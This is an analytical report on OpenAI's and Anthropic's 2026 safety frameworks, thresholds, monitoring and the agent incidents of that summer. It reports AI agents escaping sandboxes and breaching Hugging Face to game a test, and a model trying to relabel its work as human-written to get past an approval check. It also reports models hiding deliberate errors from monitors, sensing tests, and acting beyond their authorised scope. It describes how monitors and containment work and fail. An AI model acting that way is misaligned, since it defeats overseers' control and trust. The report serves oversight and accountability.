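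| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding on Astra | Held back | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Internal work that did not meet the new controls | Work that met them |
| Later in August | Still under assessment | Larger training runs for future versions | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| 28 August | Still under assessment | Some smaller experimental runs | The large training run that OpenAI had paused |
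| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Advanced cyber help for most users | Release |

OpenAI had also paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, including some of Astra's.

OpenAI's actions in early August fit the framework fairly well. OpenAI requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that it forecasts will reach it. The instruction to halt appears only under the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had reached that level. Pausing only the work that lacked the new controls was therefore a defensible response to an uncertain result.

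It is less clear whether the halt applied after the designation. It lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security standards for Critical models, and the company's September announcement contains something like a standard. It says the safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without permission.

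But these are goals rather than detailed requirements. For High models, the 2025 framework lists specific security practices, possible safeguards and ways to test them. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It began a revision in August, but neither the August nor the September announcement mentions a new version.

OpenAI can argue that it specified the necessary safeguards by building them. A stricter reader would expect a written standard first, to compare the safeguards with. This matters because OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before it designated Astra as Critical. No public evidence shows that it delayed the designation so that it could restart the run first. But a developer has an incentive to delay if it can continue under "cannot rule out" and might have to stop under "Critical".

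### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That is the framework's standard, and it sets no maximum level of risk. As with earlier models, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided.

The announcement's main figure comes from OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card describes a fixed set of such tests, which OpenAI built using automated attackers instructed to jailbreak earlier models. If the two figures come from this set, they exaggerate Astra's advantage, because OpenAI chose the prompts partly for their success against models like Sol. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training,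 so earlier exposure to the attacks doesn't fully explain Astra's result.

A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent would also be weak protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, however, and most users don't have such carefully designed prompts. OpenAI measured refusals with its other safeguards off, and in practice an attacker would also have to get past the monitors and avoid a ban.

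Tests of the whole system were more encouraging. Four private organisations, which had more information about the safeguards than ordinary users have, searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them. It accepted that some universal jailbreaks probably still exist.

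Restricted access may protect more than refusals do. OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to create an exploit that demonstrates a flaw with ordinary access, and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. A stolen or wrongly approved Daybreak Blue account would therefore be very valuable to an attacker. OpenAI requires extra account security for individual members and continues to monitor them.

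OpenAI also began to monitor what Astra does for customers, in case the model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the model rather than approving each step. For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot connect the steps of a task or stop the task automatically.

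OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told both models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. Monitors that also see the model's actions do better in some situations, and one caught every successful attack in a test where OpenAI had told Astra to break into a decoy system.

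This weakness also makes low test scores less convincing, and OpenAI relied partly on such scores to place Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide deliberate mistakes when told to, so the results do not show that Astra would do so on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried.

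The UK AI Security Institute also found before the release that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra would succeed in evading monitoring.

To address misaligned behaviour, OpenAI relied heavily on evidence that Astra was unlikely to attempt it. When OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that passing every such test does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because the model may detect that it is being tested. In late September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Astra attacked systems outside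 its assigned task more often than Sol did in simulations without OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

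## Anthropic's 2026 findings on novel weapons and misalignment risk

Anthropic changed two of its determinations in the summer of 2026, under the third version of its policy. On 9 June, it found that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" working on biological and chemical weapons, but had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic had rewritten two weeks earlier. On 14 August, it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

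Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of them, to a small number of trusted partners.

### Rewriting the novel weapons threshold

In its system cards, Anthropic calls the policy's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and more capable attackers. The current wording of CB-2, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dates from version 3.3.

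| | Before 26 May 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers make and use weapons | Substitutes for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
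| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | None stated | Work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, using only the AI of 2023 |

The new wording requires much more of the model, because a model can significantly help a team without being able to replace its best scientist. But it also covers less destructive weapons. Anthropic said only that it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern".

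### The tests on Mythos 5

Anthropic relied mostly on exercises with people, supported by two automated tests of biological design.

| Test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crop disease exercise | Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models | Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs |
| Biological attack scenarios | Five teams of three | Moderate to high uplift at most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
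| Novel chemical agents | Seven PhD chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate uplift overall |
| RNA sequence design | Eight attempts by the model, compared with 57 skilled people | Above the 75th percentile for design and the 90th for prediction |
| Assembly of altered virus shells | 1,000 unpublished sequences from a harmless virus | Highest median score of any model tested |

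Anthropic considered the crop disease exercise the strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Independent experts estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that access to the model seemed to cancel out the specialists' advantage.

The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. If all six pairs had been equally good, two generalist pairs would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five, so a modest specialist advantage could have gone unnoticed. Every pair also used the model, so there is no way to tell how much specialist knowledge would have mattered for this task without it.

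Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered truly new, and its strategic judgement was poor. It carried out plans despite noticing flaws in them, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic could not check whether the model's biological designs would work, so its assessment could have overstated or understated the model's capabilities.

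Anthropic also argued that users need considerable scientific skill to use the model well. This argument is weaker for CB-2 than for CB-1, because the new threshold assumes a well-funded team with recent PhDs, which could also hire people who are good at using language models. Anthropic itself expected better prompting and software to fix some of the model's faults, such as inventing citations and forgetting constraints in long sessions.

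In practice, Anthropic applied different burdens of proof to the two thresholds. On the automated CB-1 tests, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two virology tasks with a mark of 0.80, and 0.56 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic was not fully confident that the model had crossed CB-1, but treated it as having done so because there was no compelling evidence to the contrary. It placed the model "near the border" of CB-2 but concluded that the model was below that threshold.

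Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, so a model near the threshold would have counted as over it. Version 3 dropped this rule, a change that may have mattered as much for borderline models as the new definition of CB-2.

### Whether the old wording would have changed the result

Under the earlier wording, Anthropic would have found it very hard to conclude that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. Anthropic had asked whether a model could "significantly help threat actors", and in June it found nearly that. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

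Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the old threshold, but someone could reasonably have argued that it hadn't. The old wording gave a moderately resourced team as its example, while Anthropic's finding was about well-resourced teams. The old wording also required potential harm far beyond that of COVID-19, and Anthropic did not say whether Mythos 5 could help with weapons that destructive.

The new wording is still open to interpretation. Anthropic thought that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". If a team lacked expertise in only one of those areas, the model could let the team complete its project. Anthropic's conclusion seems to assume that the wording requires a model to be able to replace most kinds of scarce expertise.

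Crossing the CB-2 threshold would not have stopped the release. Anthropic's plan in that case was to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to give policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Anthropic took the first step anyway, adding new classifiers to Fable 5 that block advanced biology research and switch the user to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Vetted scientists can apply for access to Fable 5's full abilities.

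The main difference is that Anthropic would have had to report that it fell short of the standard it recommends to the whole industry. When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Report whether it meets that standard. For CB-2, the standard includes security strong enough to make theft unlikely even by well-resourced attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights.

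Ryan Greenblatt's objection from May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, could also apply here. This time the gap was 14 days. Some of the exercises used an earlier version of Mythos 5, so Anthropic had probably seen at least some results before it changed the threshold. It has not said whether the results influenced the new wording.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for the revision, because "significantly help" is vague enough to cover almost any useful research assistant, while the new text specifies the team, the scarce expertise and the point of comparison. Anthropic also published the evidence that raises doubts about its conclusion. But it could have addressed most of the suspicion by reporting the result under both wordings, as scientists do when they change a measure partway through a study.

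Anthropic promised to examine the remaining risk in its next Risk Report, which it published on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company still did not conclude that its models had crossed the threshold, and it rated the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty.

### From "very low" to "low"

The misalignment rating concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive resources.

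Anthropic rates misalignment risk by listing possible routes to harm and weighing what would prevent each. The public release of Fable 5 added two routes: undermining research at other AI developers and distorting decisions in major governments. Anthropic was most reassured by finding no sign of consistent harmful goals in the model. It gave less weight to monitoring because it sees much less of what a model does for outside customers than for Anthropic's own staff.

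Some of the evidence was less reassuring. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of Mythos 5 by its staff, and in nine of them the model worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, a code change needed two approvals because an AI agent had written it. The model tried to relabel the work as a human's, which would have cut the requirement to one approval, but a permission check stopped it. The model also reasoned about being tested or graded more often than earlier models had, which makes its good behaviour in tests less convincing.

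Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk as very low, though higher than it had been before Claude Mythos Preview, which it had introduced in April. The summary of the June system card first gave the rating as "low", and Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed assessment. That assessment attached no probability to either phrase, so readers could not have worked out from the evidence which was right.

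Anthropic then extended the rating to other models. It rated Claude Sonnet 5 as very low risk on 30 June. When it released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, it cited its assessment of the more capable Fable 5 and reported no new concerning alignment properties. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi described risk evaluations of the Opus models as taking place in Mythos's shadow.

Relying on an earlier assessment is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but it also carries over any mistakes. In April, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a test, the first of several such incidents. Anthropic did not notice for about three months and started reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, which had questioned the company about the incidents. The Opus 5 card came out the next day. All three "very low" ratings that summer therefore came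 after the first incident but before Anthropic could have taken full account of it.

Anthropic first published the higher risk rating of "low" in its August Risk Report and repeated it in the Opus 5.5 system card of 22 September. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The higher rating did not lead to a broad slowdown. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but its policy attaches no particular restriction to a "low" rating. The policy does require the company to explain why the benefits justify the risk.

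The report also disclosed mistakes in how Anthropic trained and supervised its models. Thezvi's list in *Anthropic Risk Report* includes training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. A model that earns better grades when its reasoning looks good may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, which makes it less useful to monitors. These mistakes weaken the evidence for a low rating, although Axios reports the cyber incidents as the reason for the rating.

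### Eleven months without classifiers

Another disclosure in the August report casts doubt on a much older determination. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the ASL-3 classifiers, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) treats this as retroactively worsening the rating for known weapons, though it notes that no rating rose above "low". Contractors are a smaller group than the public, which limits the danger. But the gap had existed for as long as the safeguards, and the published tests of the classifiers would not have revealed it, because a jailbreak test measures how well a classifier works when it is on and doesn't check whether the company has switched it on everywhere.

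### When Anthropic has to report

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so the report after August's was due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. Since version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report's coverage date was 15 July, the full 30 days before publication. The incident review began after that date, but the policy allows Anthropic to include later information without guaranteeing that it is complete.

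Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any model it releases publicly and considers significantly more capable than its predecessors. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks.

Version 3.3 changed the comparison in both cases. Anthropic previously compared a new model with those in earlier Risk Reports, but now compares it with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. In a hypothetical example, the latest Risk Report covers a model that scores 100 on a capability measure, and a gain of 10 points counts as significant. Anthropic then releases models that score 106, 112 and 118, each with a system card that analyses its risks. The second release would require an update under the old rule, because it scores 12 points more than the Risk Report's model,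 but none of the three would under the new rule, because each scores only 6 points more than the previous model.

The public would still be informed in this example, since Anthropic would have analysed all three models voluntarily. But the obligation weakens as the company publishes more. OpenAI had warned of the same problem of small steps when it designated ChatGPT agent as High.

Version 3.3 also removed chemical and biological risks from the rule for internal models. If Anthropic developed a model that was much better at designing pathogens and kept it for its own use, that ability alone would no longer require an update.

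Neither version of the policy requires an update when new evidence undermines the rating of an existing model. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating about three weeks after it started reviewing the incidents, but a regular report was due in August anyway. If it had discovered the incidents in September, it could have waited until February to publish a new rating. Safeguard failures, such as the missing classifiers, can also wait, and Anthropic generally reports them in its next Risk Report.

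### A stricter test for automated research

Version 3.4 also made the threshold for automated AI research harder to reach. Version 3.1 required double the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Since July, the pace must also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models.

Suppose that progress used to run at 9x a year and would have slowed to 3x by now without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 9x. AI has then doubled the rate, because two years at 3x would also produce 9x. That could have been enough under version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 81x a year, which equals two years at the earlier rate of 9x. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace could simply continue.

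That is a fair reading of the danger, though in this example AI would be doing much of the research and could have many chances to sabotage it. The change does not seem to have decided the August result. Benzinga reports that Anthropic found AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

### What the Trust and outside reviewers can do

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Before version 3.2, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust on its choice of outside reviewers. Since April, the Trust has had to approve that choice. Any review the Trust requests can be private, so the public may never learn what those reviewers thought.

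Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They can criticise the company openly as long as they don't reveal confidential information, but they can't block a release or change a rating.

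Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one sees each section. This makes it easier to find suitable experts, but it could mean that nobody outside the company reads the whole argument. Anthropic now has to show the full text to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The other employees get a version with minimal redactions, and the public version must disclose that each redaction exists.

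In its February review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate. METR also tested Mythos 5 before its release, and Anthropic described the results as consistent with its own finding that the model had not reached the automated research threshold.

The policy did not require METR's review. It requires outside review only for some reports on models that have crossed the automated research threshold, and Anthropic reported no such crossing in August. Anthropic could therefore decide whether to have the August report reviewed, unless the Trust requested a review.

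## Safeguards reopened after the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic cited such incidents as its reason for raising its misalignment rating in August. Both companies also had to reconsider whether they could safely train and test their models at all, a question their policies covered in much less detail.

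### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a research model that it planned to keep internal. Between 8 and 13 July, agents running on these two models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They were looking for ways to do better on the test.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described an attack on one other service and more limited access to others. A model from the same family as Astra, but with different final training, later took part in an attack on OpenAI's own systems.

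OpenAI had removed some safeguards, as it usually does in capability tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is reassuring about the released product, but capability tests have to run without such protections, so their safety depends on containment and monitoring.

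The containment failed, and nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning. According to OpenAI's 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring had focused on major training runs and on models that staff used internally, and did not cover all the training and tests in which models used tools. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated the research model. OpenAI had therefore based its level of monitoring partly on a guess about the abilities that the test was supposed to measure.

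### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before July.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchange messages with others and get forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led security staff to agents misusing an internal service during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
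| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the service and caused an outage | OpenAI took it offline, made fixes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the breach the next day |

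The alert of 27 June is the most revealing. Security staff found the agents, worked out which test they came from and saw that they were communicating without permission, so detection worked. The failure came in deciding what to do next, and better monitoring might not have changed that decision.

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly about how serious this was. In the blog post, it concedes that some early signs "should have" led to an earlier response, while in the technical report it writes that they "could have".

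Stopping the research model took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model's family, and two days later it ended all training and use of the model. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### What OpenAI changed by 18 August

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and receives rewards for success. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August.

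The company said it was slowing down because of the breach and a separate finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It said the changes were not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes.

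For the most serious alerts, responders have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when staff saw no need to stop a test they knew was behaving strangely. A precautionary designation follows the same principle, but it applies to a model for months rather than to a single job for an hour.

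OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) being monitored. Constantin described this as a fifth of the machine, which is a little too high, because 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of inference is a sixth of the total. The share also varies a lot between jobs, and the estimate excludes computation that needs no monitoring.

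OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July activity through it. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported. This was an easier test than it appears, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising this behaviour.

OpenAI also changed how it trains its models. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked. OpenAI therefore began rewarding models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping, and for distrusting instructions from other agents with no authority to give them.

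### Which steps the framework required

The breach clearly triggered OpenAI's duty under the Preparedness Framework to review failing safeguards, but the framework doesn't require the company to pause training during the review. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, but doesn't specify any consequence either.

| Step | Basis |
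|---|---|
| Reviewing the failed safeguards | Required, with no deadline |
| Stricter controls on Astra from 7 August | Required if OpenAI forecast that Astra would reach Critical |
| Two-week pause on models meant for release | Mostly management's choice |
| Holding the largest run until 28 August | Management's choice, unless OpenAI expected the run to produce a Critical model |
| Monitoring all training and tests with tools at Sol's level | Disputed |
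| Pausing training and internal use in September | Partly required, because Astra was Critical by then |

The Astra controls have the clearest basis. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI wrote that rule, the clearest about dangerous development, for Critical models. The research model behind the breach had no published rating, so it is unclear whether the rule applied to it.

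The monitoring is harder to classify because of February's dispute over misalignment safeguards. Under the critics' interpretation, OpenAI also needed these safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model was rated High in cybersecurity and OpenAI was running many instances of it. OpenAI could respond that testing a model doesn't count as deploying it, and the framework doesn't settle the question.

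OpenAI said the new approach "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. It had found that its rules covered too little, and it promised to revise them.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

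This is much better evidence for the new monitoring than the July replay, because OpenAI could not have prepared for this particular incident. But it is only one case, and it provides no information about incidents the monitors missed.

News reports differ on what led to the pause. The Greek technology site Infocom, relaying TechCrunch, links it to several incidents, including some involving government websites and one in which an agent accessed a public chatbot during training and users' images leaked. OpenAI later said it had paused to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost".

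Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". This does not rule out that agents could do so with some effort.

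Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, relying heavily on that model's good results in alignment tests. Such results therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a newer version.

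The framework's general standard for safeguards gave OpenAI grounds to hold the model back, but no specific alignment result would automatically block a release. Another management team could have decided from the same tests that monitoring would compensate.

### Safety cases before a new framework

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and Google DeepMind requires them before some releases. OpenAI wanted something similar much earlier, before continuing any major reinforcement learning run.

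OpenAI wrote that such documentation "should be required" and called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It restarted training three days later and doesn't appear to have published a safety case for the restarted runs.

By November, OpenAI had a firmer rule that every research job in which a model works as an agent must link to an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. OpenAI enforces decisions to stop jobs through a central system called Control Room. Each job has an identification number, and a model can produce output only while Control Room authorises that number. Once OpenAI decides to stop a job, output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests fail.

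Control Room directly addresses a weakness from July, when OpenAI was still finding versions of the research model ten days after the alert. The safety-case rule could prove strict or a formality, depending on who approves the cases, how often they refuse, and whether a general case can cover thousands of routine jobs.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November, sets out different protections for each stage.

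| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Research and training | Isolated environments without access to the live internet |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| Public release | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale |

The middle stage is risky because staff can let models use the internet, the messaging service Slack, OpenAI's code and its internal systems, so isolation no longer helps much. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI relies more at this stage on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. The monitoring is aimed especially at attempts to get around security limits or send out sensitive data. OpenAI accepted that asking for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training would slow its releases.

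OpenAI appears not to have published the revised Preparedness Framework by late November, three months after promising it. In September the company was still working on a framework to codify the safety-case guidelines. Its most important new rules were therefore in blog posts, and the April 2025 text remained the formal policy.

This may affect how well California can enforce them under SB 53, which holds developers to their published frameworks. A company that drops a practice described only in a blog post might not break any commitment covered by the law. However, OpenAI was changing its practices almost every month, and a formal rewrite in August would probably have needed revising by October.

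The revision may draw on proposals in a later OpenAI statement. The company proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, it wanted the main criterion to be how well people can monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. It also argued that all developers should share such standards, since it had paused in September without knowing whether its competitors were being as careful.

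### Anthropic's halt and its delayed training run

Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. On 30 July, it announced that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

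OpenAI's disclosure very likely prompted the review, although the timing alone does not prove it. If so, Anthropic found its own safeguard failure because a competitor had admitted to one. In three months, none of the review intervals or capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy had led it to find the incidents.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July. It said in a 31 August post that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These steps were similar to OpenAI's but narrower, because Anthropic stopped particular kinds of work rather than all training of its latest models.

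They were also voluntary. Anthropic's current policy has no rule for what to do when a test environment fails, and its few commitments to delay development depend on what competitors do. Version 2.2 of the policy would at least have required the company to treat weak security as a possible reason to restrict a model, though that version mainly addressed stolen weights and misuse by customers.

Anthropic later decided to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Infocom reports that the delay was six weeks and that Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any security incidents, which distinguishes it from the safeguards reopened in response to them. Even so, the summer's incidents may well have influenced which security and alignment standards Anthropic considered good enough.

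The delay was most likely voluntary, though the policy could conceivably have played a part. By its filing of 10 November, Anthropic had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is one condition of its commitments to delay. But it has not publicly claimed to have the evidence about competitors that those commitments also require.

### How long each step took

| | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, September | Anthropic |
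|---|---|---|---|
| From event to detection | 8 days after agents first breached Hugging Face's production systems | 15 minutes | About three months |
| From detection to the first halt | Same day | Apparently the same day | Same day, for external cyber evaluations |
| From detection to disclosure | 2 days | Up to 5 days | 7 days |

Nearly all the delay came before the companies recognised an incident. Once they did, they stopped the relevant work quickly and told the public within about a week. The eight-day figure for July understates OpenAI's delay, because staff had seen agents communicating and using the internet in late May, almost eight weeks before the 19 July alert.

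OpenAI was slower to disclose events that nobody outside the company had noticed. It admitted its part in the July breach after Hugging Face had already announced the breach. It announced its two-week training pause only in the statement of 18 August, which described the pause in the past tense.

The three incidents are also only those the companies described in most detail. After July, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those events must have gone unnoticed, or at least unreported, for some time, so the 15 minutes in September was not OpenAI's usual speed.

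### The outside reviews

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings about the breach. It also gave access to METR and to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, so that they could investigate why the models had behaved as they did. METR and Redwood published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them, and were less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI put more emphasis on cheating, though it also found that many agents already had the answer and continued the attack because they wrongly believed the scoring required more.

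The difference affects which safeguard would help, because keeping answers off the internet would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer and is acting to protect its grade.

METR and Redwood published a second review, a pilot, on 22 October. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The monitoring weakness is awkward for OpenAI because its response to the events of July relied so heavily on monitoring. OpenAI's own account of its defences would not have been enough to reveal the weakness.

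ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, although OpenAI had already described several of the incidents itself.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced longer reviews inside the company in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR would examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research would assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire would analyse the internal workings of models during training, and Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

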